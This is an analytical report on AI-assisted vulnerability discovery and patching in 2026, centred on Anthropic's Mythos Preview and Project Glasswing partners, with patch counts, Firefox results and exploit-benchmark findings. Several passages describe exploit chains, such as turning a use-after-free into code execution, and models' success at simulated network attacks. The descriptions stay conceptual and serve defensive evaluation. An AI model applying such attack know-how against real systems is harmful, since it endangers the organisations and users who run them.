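On 13 May, Palo Alto Networks said it had patched all important vulnerabilities in the cloud services it runs for customers. For products that customers run themselves, such as firewalls, it said patches were available, but customers still had to install them.

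The company searched more than 130 products, checked the results and prepared patches in 36 days, which is fast for so many products. It did not give a discovery date for each flaw, so 36 days is the longest it could have taken to patch any flaw found after testing began. It releases advisories once a month, so it may have held some finished patches until the May release.

Some flaws could still be unpatched even if the company's statement is true. The company did not define "important", and a product can have a patch available without having one for every known flaw. The statement also did not cover CyberArk's products.

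Attacks on CVE-2026-0257 began within four days of the advisory. Although Palo Alto Networks had released an update, a customer that took a week to test and install it would still have been vulnerable when the attacks began.

For customers who needed more time, the company planned to expand virtual patching, in which a security product blocks attempts to exploit a flaw without changing the vulnerable program. In May, it estimated that organisations had three to five months before attacks built with AI became normal. It intended to fix every flaw it found before models capable of building such attacks became widely available to attackers.

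### Microsoft: a smaller release in May, then a surge

Microsoft releases most of its security fixes for customers' own machines on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of each month, and updates its cloud services continuously. Microsoft forecast that its monthly releases would grow, but the May release, ten days before Anthropic's report, was smaller than April's.

Sources differ on how much smaller the May total was. The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) counted at least 118 flaws. CrowdStrike, another partner, counted 130 in *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026), and The Record's *Microsoft on pace to break annual vulnerability record* (2026) gives more than 137.

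| Source | April | May | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs on Security | 167 | At least 118 | 29% |
| CrowdStrike | 164 | 130 | 21% |
| The Record | 173 | More than 137 | 21% |

As The Record explains, the totals vary because some analysts include flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser, flaws in the open-source Chromium code that Edge uses, and fixes that Microsoft shipped earlier in the month.

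Cloud flaws probably explain much of the difference between the two lower May counts. CrowdStrike listed 30 critical flaws, including 14 cloud service flaws that Microsoft had already fixed without any action by customers. The remaining 16 match the number of critical flaws that Krebs on Security reported. Leaving out the cloud flaws would also explain why Krebs on Security's total was about a dozen lower than CrowdStrike's.

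Microsoft called the May release large for a "hotpatch month", when some customers can install fixes without restarting their machines. It was comparing May with other hotpatch months, so the description is consistent with the drop from April.

The forecast soon proved right. Harper's *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes* lists 206 fixes for June and 570 for July. Splashtop's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) lists 974 for September and 1,413 for October, more than ten times any of the May counts.

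Splashtop counted 1,094 flaws in the November release, fewer than in October's, but analysts again disagreed on the total. Lambert (2026), in *For November, Patch Tuesday means a to-do list that starts with Outlook*, reached 1,240 by adding 165 Chromium fixes to Microsoft's 1,094 and leaving out 19 other entries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (2026) calls November a record, although Splashtop counted more flaws in October.

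According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), Microsoft had released more than 5,100 patches in 2026 by 10 November, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. The increase shows that Microsoft could expand its patching capacity, from the low hundreds of fixes a month in spring to more than a thousand a month by autumn. Microsoft credited AI with helping to find and fix the flaws, though it said in May that no one model was behind the rise.

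It is unknown whether Microsoft was also fixing each flaw faster, because a flaw fixed in the October release might have been found that month or in April. If Microsoft found more flaws than it fixed, its backlog grew despite the record releases. To settle the question, Microsoft would have to publish when each flaw was found or how many confirmed flaws were still waiting to be fixed.

### Oracle: a new monthly schedule, but no figure for speed

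Oracle had normally released its security patches once a quarter. At the end of April it announced that it would also release smaller sets of patches for critical flaws in the months between. The first came on 28 May, six days after Anthropic wrote that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster.

In its own announcement, Oracle said AI was increasing the speed and scale of its work and that it was using Mythos Preview and OpenAI models to find flaws sooner. It did not say how many times faster it had become. Oracle may have given Anthropic a figure privately, but neither company published the timings behind the claim.

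The monthly schedule shortens the wait between finishing a patch and releasing it. Previously, a critical patch that just missed a quarterly release would have waited about 13 weeks, unless Oracle treated it as an emergency. Now it waits at most five weeks. If patches are ready at random times, the average wait falls from about six and a half weeks to just over two. These figures don't include the time Oracle takes to find a flaw or write the patch.

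Oracle (2026) lists 35 new patches in the advisory for its first monthly release, while SecurityWeek's *Oracle’s First Monthly Patches Resolve 77 Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a total of 77. The other 42 are additional CVEs in components that Oracle includes in its products. At least three of those could not be exploited in the Oracle product concerned.

Of the 35 flaws, nine were in bundled components such as Apache Kafka and Tomcat, and Oracle credited outside researchers with another nine. Oracle probably found the other 17 itself, but the count doesn't show how many of those it found with AI.

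As at Microsoft, the later releases were much larger:

- The quarterly release in April had 481 new patches, according to Oracle (2026). The July release had 1,449, which Oracle's *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released* (2026) attributes partly to AI and partly to wider product coverage, faster engineering and the broad scope of quarterly releases.
- The October release had 1,295 patches, according to finanzen.at's *Oracle-Patchday mit 1295 Sicherheitspatches* (2026).
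- Among the monthly releases, June had 245 patches and August was due to have 945, according to an advance notice from Oracle (2026). The September release fixed more than 650 flaws, as reported in finanzen.at's *Oracle patcht mehr als 650 Sicherheitslücken* (2026).

Adding these figures together may count some patches twice. Arghire explains in *Oracle Debuts Monthly Critical Security Patch Updates* that the July release would also contain the patches from May and June. If Oracle counted all 280 of those again, July had 1,169 new patches, still more than twice as many as April.

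Oracle probably found most of the July flaws itself. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Patches Over 1,400 Vulnerabilities With Quarterly Security Updates* (2026) notes that outside researchers received credit for only a few dozen. But Oracle did not say when it found the rest, so the July release does not show how much faster Oracle was fixing them.

### Apple's 52 fixes in May

Apple released fixes for at least 52 vulnerabilities on 11 May. Its iPhone updates usually fix about 20, according to Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, quoted by Krebs on Security. Apple also sent fixes to phones as old as the iPhone 6s.

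Krebs on Security and The Record both mention Apple's access to Glasswing alongside its 52 fixes, but neither reports that Mythos Preview found any of the flaws. Apple had been a partner for at least five weeks, so the model could have contributed. The size of the release could also have other causes, such as more reports from outside researchers or a batch of fixes that happened to be ready together.

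Google fixed 127 flaws in a May update to its Chrome browser, up from 30 the month before, but the same caution applies. These releases don't credit the model, so they show only that the two partners were fixing more flaws than usual.

### Why it is quicker to fix your own service

Cloudflare can find a flaw, write the patch and install it without involving anyone outside the company. It knows which version is running, can watch what happens after a change, and can undo a patch that causes trouble. When Microsoft fixed 14 critical flaws in its cloud in May, customers were likewise protected without doing anything.

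Companies that run a service themselves still have to patch it carefully. Oracle's cloud teams follow the company's procedures for approving changes, and Cloudflare takes days over fixes that its agents write in minutes.

Software companies must often patch several versions of the same product. In April, Oracle told database customers in a support note that adding all the new security fixes to older versions was not technically feasible. SiliconANGLE's *A cybersecurity harbinger* (2026), which quotes the leaked note, reports that Oracle urged customers to move to newer versions and change their update plans. Customers on an old version might therefore have to upgrade the whole database to get some of the fixes.

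Even customers with the right version may have to update several programs. Three of the flaws fixed in Oracle's May release affected version 23 of its database software. Customers had to patch the database, the Grid software that helps manage groups of database servers, and the client programs that connect to them. An older database without the flaws was still vulnerable if it ran under an unpatched version of Grid.

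In volunteer projects, by contrast, the person who finds a flaw usually can't change the official code, and the maintainer who can may be working on it in their spare time. Anthropic said that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches.

For comparison, Claude Security customers patched at least 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributed that speed largely to the customers fixing their own code. It did not say how many flaws they had found, so the share they fixed is unknown. Still, the figure shows that companies can make many repairs quickly when they don't have to wait for someone else's approval.

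Anthropic also said that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. It gave this figure while discussing open-source maintainers, so it cannot be used as an average for the partners. Most of those maintainers had yet to patch the flaws Anthropic had reported. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slowest cases and will rise as maintainers fix them.

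### Why customers don't install every patch at once

Customers have good reasons to test an update before installing it everywhere. Microsoft's October release stopped some users from adding certain office printers, and Microsoft did not fix this until its November release, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026). The November release also fixed a problem that had left some USB audio devices not working after recent security updates. Companies with their own specialised software have even more reason to test, since Microsoft can miss problems like these.

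HotHardware's *Microsoft Smashes Patch Tuesday Record With 974 Security Fixes* warns that companies will need more time to test their own software against the larger releases. A faster schedule at Microsoft or Oracle may therefore move part of the backlog to their customers.

Some delays have little to do with testing. Vipin Samar, who leads database security engineering at Oracle, told Cloud Wars that organisations put off security improvements because of long approvals, limited budgets and fear of interrupting their work. Cloud Wars' *Oracle Targets Faster Patching as AI Threats Intensify* (2026) reports that Oracle made some of its patching and security tools free for a limited time to reduce the cost.

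Oracle has received reports of attacks that succeeded because customers had not applied available patches. In its advisory, Oracle suggests that customers block certain network traffic or remove users' permissions until they apply the patch, but warns that either measure may break an application.

Customers can at least use the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack to decide which patches to install first. Goettl said in November that the list had grown by only 217 during the year, while vendors and researchers had assigned about 95,000 CVEs. That difference is large enough to make the list a useful guide, even though attackers may be using other vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed.

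Severity labels are less reliable for this purpose. The only flaw in Microsoft's November release that attackers were known to be using was rated moderate, the lowest rating in the release. It was in Outlook, and Splashtop notes that the fix came with the Office updates, separately from the Windows updates. A company that installed every critical Windows patch on the first day would still have been vulnerable to the attack.

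## How much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. The size of its advantage in finding flaws is uncertain, because partners also changed their harnesses, spent more and searched more code. No partner has published a test that separates these causes. The best-documented case is the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, was not a partner.

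### The tenfold claim

Anthropic wrote in May that several partners had told it they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. It did not name the partners or give their rates before and after. Its example was Cloudflare's total of 2,000 bugs, but it did not say how many bugs Cloudflare used to find in the same length of time.

The ratio can also depend on what is counted. Palo Alto Networks, for example, had a larger increase in individual flaws than in CVEs.

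Anthropic did not say that the model alone caused the increase. There are at least five possible causes:

| Possible cause | How it could raise the number | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | Finds flaws that older models miss | Old and new models in one harness, with the same code and budget |
| Better harness | Covers more code and confirms more findings | One model in the old and new harnesses |
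| More staff and computing | Allows more searches and checks | One model and harness with small and large budgets |
| Free credits | Remove a reason to limit the search | What the partner would have searched at its own expense |
| First full scan of old code | Uncovers flaws that have built up over years | First and later scans with the same model and harness |

The effects of these causes multiply. Suppose the maker of the invented mail server used to find five flaws a month and now finds 50. If it searches four times as much code, and its new harness finds 1.6 times as many flaws in the same code, the new model needs to find only about 1.6 times as many flaws as the old one to explain the rest of the increase. If the company changed only the model, the model explains the whole increase.

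A fair test would run each model in each harness on the same version of the code. It would need several runs, because results vary even when nothing changes. The company would also have to leave the flaws unfixed until the end, or the later runs would have fewer to find.

### Cloudflare: many of the same bugs, but unfinished chains

Cloudflare came closer to running this test than any other partner. It ran other leading models in the same harness, and they found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs". But those models often identified an interesting bug, explained why it mattered and then stopped without showing whether an attacker could use it. Mythos Preview could go on to combine several minor bugs into an exploit chain.

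Cloudflare gave the example of a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has already given up. An attacker might use the bug to read and change other parts of the program's memory, then use that access to redirect the program. Finally, the attacker could take over the system by running pieces of the program's existing code in a new order.

This skill affects the severity of the findings more than their number. If the other models could find most of the same bugs, Cloudflare's total would have been large even without Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview may have contributed more to the count of 400 serious bugs, because a minor bug can become serious as part of a chain. But Cloudflare did not name the other models or count their findings, so "a fair number" could mean a third of the bugs or nearly all of them.

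Cloudflare said a clean comparison was difficult because Mythos Preview did a different kind of work. The harness may also have favoured Mythos Preview, since Cloudflare had used the model to adapt the harness to the model's strengths. Some of the benefit of the better harness was therefore also due to the model.

### Palo Alto Networks: three models and a first full scan

Because Palo Alto Networks also used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, Mythos Preview's contribution depends on how many flaws it alone found.

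Suppose Mythos Preview found 50 of the 75 flaws and the other two models found 45, including 20 that Mythos Preview also found. Without Mythos Preview, the company would still have found 45 flaws, so Mythos Preview added 30. Palo Alto Networks has not published the real overlap.

The May results also came from the company's first full AI scan, so old flaws that the company needed to find only once may explain part of the increase.

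### Microsoft: "not driven by any one model"

Microsoft wrote in May that the growth in reported flaws was "not driven by any one model or any one change". It said reports had been rising for several years as automated tools improved, more outside researchers took part, and people inside and outside the company used AI more.

In its progress report, Anthropic quoted the same note's forecast that releases would "continue trending larger for some time", but left out Microsoft's explanation. Anthropic presented the forecast as a sign that patches in general were coming out faster, and did not say that Mythos Preview was the cause. But the quotation appears among evidence of the model's performance, so readers could easily draw that conclusion, which Microsoft's forecast doesn't support.

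Microsoft was more specific about its own scanning harness, MDASH, which it credited with finding 16 CVEs in Windows networking and login software. It presented all 16 as part of the May release, but according to the same post, it had patched two of them in April. The other 14 make up 10% to 12% of the May release, depending on whose total one uses.

MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents and several models. Microsoft says MDASH gets its results with generally available models, which would exclude Mythos Preview, but the company does not list the models used to find each of the 16 CVEs.

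Microsoft says "the harness does the work, and the model is one input". Its best example is one of the two April flaws, in a Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. The service copied a record that pointed to a block of memory, then released that block twice, once for the original and once for the copy, which could let an attacker take over the computer. The evidence was spread across six files, and the strongest clue was that the code handled the same kind of copy correctly elsewhere.

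A model that reads one file at a time would miss this flaw, so the harness has to help the model compare files. But Microsoft did not publish a test of a single strong model on the same code. It also has a commercial reason to emphasise the harness, which some customers are already testing.

Using generally available models, MDASH also reproduced 88.45% of the 1,507 known flaws in CyberGym, a public test. The next system on the leaderboard was about five points behind. These scores are weak evidence of how well the systems find new flaws, because CyberGym describes each flaw to the model in advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the best systems are close to the highest score the test allows.

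Microsoft can switch models in MDASH by changing one setting, so it could compare Mythos Preview with other models fairly easily, but it has not published such a comparison.

### Firefox: 22 vulnerabilities, then 271

Anthropic's researchers carried out the first of two AI searches of Firefox, using Claude Opus 4.6 for two weeks. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they started with the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, and then moved on to other parts of the browser. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. By the time the team had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program.

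The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team*, the reports described 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs. Mozilla fixed the vulnerabilities in Firefox 148.

Mozilla ran the second search itself, with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this search.

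| | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early version of Mythos Preview |
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| High severity | 14 (64%) | 180 (66%) |
| Lower severity | 8 | 91 (80 moderate, 11 low) |

The total rose about twelvefold, but the share of high-severity flaws hardly changed. Mozilla rates a flaw high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it. It rates an equally serious flaw moderate if the victim must take unusual and complex steps. A low-severity bug is little more than an annoyance, such as a harmless crash.

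The number of CVEs gives a different impression. Mozilla issued 22 CVEs after the first search, but it groups bugs found by its own staff under shared CVEs. Firefox 150 had three such groups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than the 271 found with Mythos Preview because it includes bugs that Mozilla found with other models, by hand or by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs to make it fail).

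Another three CVEs in Firefox 150 credit Anthropic, but its researchers had reported those flaws separately a couple of months earlier. Searching the advisory for Anthropic's name therefore turns up only these three CVEs, and none from Mozilla's search with Mythos Preview.

### How Mozilla's method changed between the two searches

Mozilla said it made progress mainly because the models had become more capable and it had become much better at using them. After fixing the first flaws Anthropic reported, it built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. It first ran this harness with Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, and found many previously unknown vulnerabilities.

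Mozilla then spread the search across many temporary virtual machines, each examining one file. It connected the harness to its systems for removing duplicates, tracking bugs and releasing fixes. The engineers who received the reports helped adjust the harness. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could put it straight into a working system.

The two Firefox searches therefore differed in the model, the harness, the people running them and probably the amount of computing. To isolate the model's effect, Mozilla would have to publish how many flaws Opus 4.6 found in the finished system with the same effort.

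Mozilla's monthly totals provide a partial answer. Throughout 2025 it fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. The number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, then to 423 in April:

| Source of the bugs fixed in April | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same system | About 37 |
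| Fuzzing and other methods | About 37 |
| Outside reports | 41 |

Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423 bugs, or nearly three-quarters. Firefox's total would have risen sharply even without them, since the remaining 115 or so are roughly four to six times the total for a normal month in 2025.

In the same system, Mythos Preview accounted for about eight times as many fixes as the other models. But Mozilla did not say how long it ran each model. If it gave Mythos Preview most of the computing time, that explains part of the difference. The other models might also have found some of the same bugs if Mozilla had run them for longer.

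Old code may also have contributed to the increase. In March, Mozilla predicted that widely used software contained a large backlog of bugs that AI could now find. Its published sample of AI-found Firefox bugs includes one that was 20 years old. Another, which fuzzers had missed for years, involved a web page table with more than 65,535 rows, too many for the space the browser had set aside for the count.

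### Objections to the Firefox comparison

A reader of the Linux news site LWN called the comparison poor experimental design, saying that the two models should have searched the same code under the same conditions and that the results should have been tested for statistical significance. Another reader, malmedal (2026), replied in *another positive from the blog* that Mozilla was trying to improve its software, not write an academic paper, and that its results were still useful to people evaluating the model.

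The objection about the conditions is valid. Statistical significance is less of a problem, because chance is unlikely to explain an increase from 22 to 271, and a significance test could not separate the effect of a better model from that of a better harness.

Mozilla also said that finding 180 high-severity bugs does not usually mean finding 180 ways to take over a computer, because an attacker who exploits one bug normally still has to escape the sandbox and get past the operating system's defences. This reduces the danger from each bug, but it applies to both searches, so it does not explain the twelvefold increase.

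Mozilla had found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. Mozilla considered this encouraging because it suggests that the flaws are finite and that defenders could eventually find them all. It also means the model's advantage in Firefox was the amount of expert-level work it could do, which depends partly on how much computing a company can afford.

### Was Mozilla a partner?

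Mozilla was almost certainly not a Glasswing partner. Anthropic lists it with the external testers, and Mozilla describes its work as a "continued collaboration with Anthropic" without mentioning Glasswing. That collaboration began before Glasswing launched.

Krebs on Security nevertheless wrote that the 271 flaws were reportedly found during the "Glasswing evaluation", and Epoch AI includes Mozilla among the companies that worked with Anthropic on the project. Anthropic chose the partners, so its classification is the better guide.

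Partners may also have had a stronger model than Mozilla did. According to Epoch AI, an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyberattacks, while the version partners received on 7 April was much better. Mozilla did not say which early version it used.

### Outside tests of attack skill

Anthropic also cited four outside tests of the model in its report. In the first, which used simulated company networks, Britain's AI Security Institute found in April that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

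By May, the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and a second, of an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the first simulation in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them.

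In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports a similar pattern in seven earlier models, where each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress. If searching for flaws works similarly, free credits could have improved partners' results by letting them use more tokens, even if the model had stayed the same.

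ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, gave nine models 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch for each flaw. Each model had three attempts per flaw and used the same basic harness. The table shows how many flaws three of the models took to each stage:

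| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside V8 | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Ran the attacker's code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The gap widens as the task gets closer to a complete attack, much as Cloudflare found. When Lee and Brumley also tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own coding tool, it gained some control in 20 cases instead of 13 and ran the attacker's code in one. The average cost of an attempt fell from $51 to $10. The harness clearly mattered, but it closed little of the gap at the final stage.

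*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave the models 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggered it. With some standard defences switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and Opus 4.6 15 times. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI each ran in their own company's coding tool, so these results do not separate the effect of the model from that of the tool. Anthropic worked with the researchers behind both benchmarks to test Mythos Preview.

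### Why attack skill does not settle how many flaws a partner will find

In both benchmarks, the researchers tell the model about a known flaw, whereas a partner must find unknown ones in a large body of code. A model could therefore be much better at exploiting flaws but only slightly better at finding them. Skill at exploiting flaws still helps the search indirectly, because a model that can demonstrate a flaw gives engineers fewer false positives to check.

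XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, came closer to measuring discovery. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes the test, which used old versions of web applications with known flaws. The model had to find a flaw and prove that it could exploit it. Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller.

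Even a 55% cut in missed flaws would usually mean much less than a tenfold increase in flaws found. If Opus 4.6 found half the flaws in a program, Mythos Preview would find about 78%, or just over one and a half times as many. It would find ten times as many only if Opus 4.6 found fewer than 6%. That is possible in code where earlier searches have removed the easy flaws, but it is unlikely to be typical.

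XBOW also estimated what each model would cost to run. Mythos Preview was not the best choice for the same money in XBOW's tests, and Ziegler concluded that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often better. Partners using free credits had less reason to choose GPT-5.5 instead.

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from a wider range of evidence. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cybersecurity tests, most of which measure attack skill. It could not separate the model's contribution to finding flaws from the effect of increased spending. It found that 21 large organisations published 3.6 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs in May as in a typical month of 2025. This is well below a tenfold increase, though many flaws found that spring were not yet public.

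Epoch AI's strongest counterexample is curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability, which was low-severity, along with four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than the earlier tools. Opus 4.6 had also searched Firefox for two weeks, yet Mythos Preview helped Mozilla find 271 more vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview may have found less in curl because curl is much smaller than Firefox, so the earlier tools could search it more thoroughly than Opus 4.6 could search Firefox.

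## How far can outsiders check the partners' results?

Outsiders can check some individual flaws, such as those in Palo Alto Networks' advisories, but not the partners' total of more than 10,000. Anthropic has not published a list of them, and public vulnerability records omit many flaws and rarely identify the tool that found the rest. The security firm VulnCheck has tracked Anthropic's published findings since April, but those are mainly in open-source software and can't be used to check the partners' total.

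### Why Anthropic gave totals instead of a list

In May, Anthropic gave only totals and a few examples, because many of the flaws were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period and a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers. Even a short entry such as "memory error in the mail server's attachment code" would show someone with a capable model where to search. Anthropic promised "much more detail" once most users had installed the patches.

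The partners' agreements with Anthropic also contained confidentiality terms. Anthropic said the partners had asked for these terms because they wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). A bank known to have hundreds of unpatched flaws, for example, would be an attractive target.

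The terms also made it harder for partners to warn others. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US Congress, objected to this in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, included in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He argued that a large hospital with access to the model should be free to warn smaller hospitals that use similar software. He described a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic replied that there had never been one specific to Glasswing, but confirmed that the partners' agreements included confidentiality protections.

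### What partners could share after the change

In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their part in Glasswing and share findings, working methods, tools and code from the programme. According to Babu, they could share these with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They still had to follow responsible disclosure norms, which would usually rule out publishing details of an unpatched flaw.

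American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* explains that the change let JPMorganChase pass findings to smaller banks outside the programme. If the bank found a flaw in payment software that many banks buy, it could warn the others before the patch was ready.

Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to the letter. But American Banker reports that Gottheimer released the letter on 18 May, after Anthropic had started telling partners about the change. Anthropic may have received the letter earlier, so we can't tell from the dates whether it prompted the change.

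Partners could now publish their results, but they did not have to, and most of their individual counts remain unknown.

### What CVE records can and cannot show

A CVE record can confirm that a flaw existed and show which product versions it affected. CVE records are much less useful for checking a partner's total, because flaws in a company's internal systems or cloud services often get no CVE, one CVE can cover several flaws, and few advisories name the tool that found the flaw.

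Because of these gaps, outsiders could miss most of a large total. Suppose the partners found 10,000 real flaws, and half were in internal systems or cloud services and got no CVE. If the partners grouped the other 5,000 as Palo Alto Networks did in May, at about three flaws per CVE, they would publish about 1,700 CVEs. If one advisory in ten named Mythos Preview, a search for the model's name would find about 170. Finding so few would therefore be consistent with a total of 10,000. Even finding all 1,700 would not confirm that total, because the partners also used other tools and received reports from outside researchers.

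In April, VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 matches. Of these, 35 concerned Anthropic's own tools or products connected to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic or researchers working with it. Those 40 records described flaws in software from Mozilla, wolfSSL, F5, FreeBSD and OpenSSL, none of which Anthropic had named as a partner, and 30 of the 40 records dated from before the launch. VulnCheck could link only one, a flaw in FreeBSD, directly to Glasswing.

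The search was unlikely to find the partners' work, because an engineer who uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in their own company's product has little reason to credit Anthropic. VulnCheck also noted that the organisations that issue CVEs fill in the credits in different ways.

Counting all serious CVEs avoids the problem of missing credits. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity CVEs in June and 2,500 in July. Before the launch, the monthly record was about 490. The 21 include seven of the eleven outside partners named at launch, but not Cloudflare or Palo Alto Networks.

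June and July together had about 3,070 more serious CVEs than two months at the old monthly record would have had. One would expect such an increase if the partners found thousands of serious flaws in spring and published them as patches became ready. But the count includes flaws found with other models or by people, and Epoch AI cautions that greater interest in bug hunting may explain part of the rise.

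### VulnCheck's tracking from April to November

Since April, Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, has kept a public list of CVEs traceable to Anthropic. Garrity compiles it from CVE records, security advisories on GitHub, changes to Linux and Anthropic's own ledger, and reads advisories by hand to catch any that a search would miss.

Anthropic opened the ledger on 22 May. Each entry starts as a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of a finding. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the details have not changed. A match does not prove that the flaw is real or when Anthropic found it. Anthropic says the date beside each hash comes from its own records and may be earlier than the hash itself.

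VulnCheck's reports give these numbers:

| Date of report | CVEs traced to Anthropic | Ledger entries | Entries marked fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | 40 | No ledger yet | No ledger yet |
| 9 June | Not given | 1,611 | 27 |
| 28 July | 126 | 1,611 | 27 |
| 8 September | Not given | 2,736 | 202 |
| 9 November | 442 | 7,349 | 217 |

The ledger did not change between its launch and early September. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted more than 150 findings that were past their disclosure deadline by July but that Anthropic had not published. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already overdue.

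Besides the 217 fixed entries, the November ledger had 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, 193 that it had yet to report, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The 4,866 are 92% of the entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals, and 13% of all 37,966 findings. Poireault incorrectly gives the 92% figure as almost 13%.

Anthropic's ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but this is weak evidence that repairs had stalled. The count of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over the same period, to 629. Garrity, who considered the ledger's small increase damning, noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard already had 421 patched flaws in September, about twice the ledger's 202.

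The reason for the difference is unclear. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it properly. Anthropic may also be slow to mark entries as fixed, since it updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches.

Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 CVEs, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That is about 0.5%, compared with 1.4% for all CVEs in the first half of the year. However, many of the 442 were recent, and attacks often begin months after a flaw becomes public.

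### Why the ledger does not test the partners' count

The ledger covers flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software, so it is almost no use for checking how many flaws the partners found in their own products. This is easy to miss because Garrity's reports describe the ledger as the results of Project Glasswing.

Open-source findings are also easier for outsiders to check, because maintainers can publish their own verdicts, which readers can compare with Anthropic's. By November the curl project had published 34 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. VulnCheck reports that curl decided 19 of the 34 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate covers findings that outside firms had reviewed, so curl's results do not directly contradict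 it.

Outsiders cannot check a partner's results when the partner searches its own private code and does not publish what it finds. Anthropic wrote in June that some partners had been working with third parties to triage the model's findings, but it did not name those firms or publish their error rates.

### Did the partners have a reason to exaggerate?

In flyingpenguin's view, Glasswing has "the substance of a marketing partnership". Anthropic restricted the model because it was so capable, and the companies with access then vouched for its abilities. Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in usage credits, and some of them sell products that protect against the threat they described.

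flyingpenguin uses Palo Alto Networks as its main example. The company's May guide recommends its own products for one security task after another. It also gives customers three to five months to prepare for attacks built with AI, down from six to eighteen months in the April guide, without explaining how it reached either estimate.

Anthropic has a similar interest. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* points out that the company sells Claude Security as protection against the kind of attack it was warning about.

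The partners' interests matter more if they also decided which flaws were serious. A Reuters report carried by CP24 (2026) says the partners "considered" the 10,000 flaws high or critical. This suggests that the partners rated their own findings, though the wording may be the reporter's and not Anthropic's.

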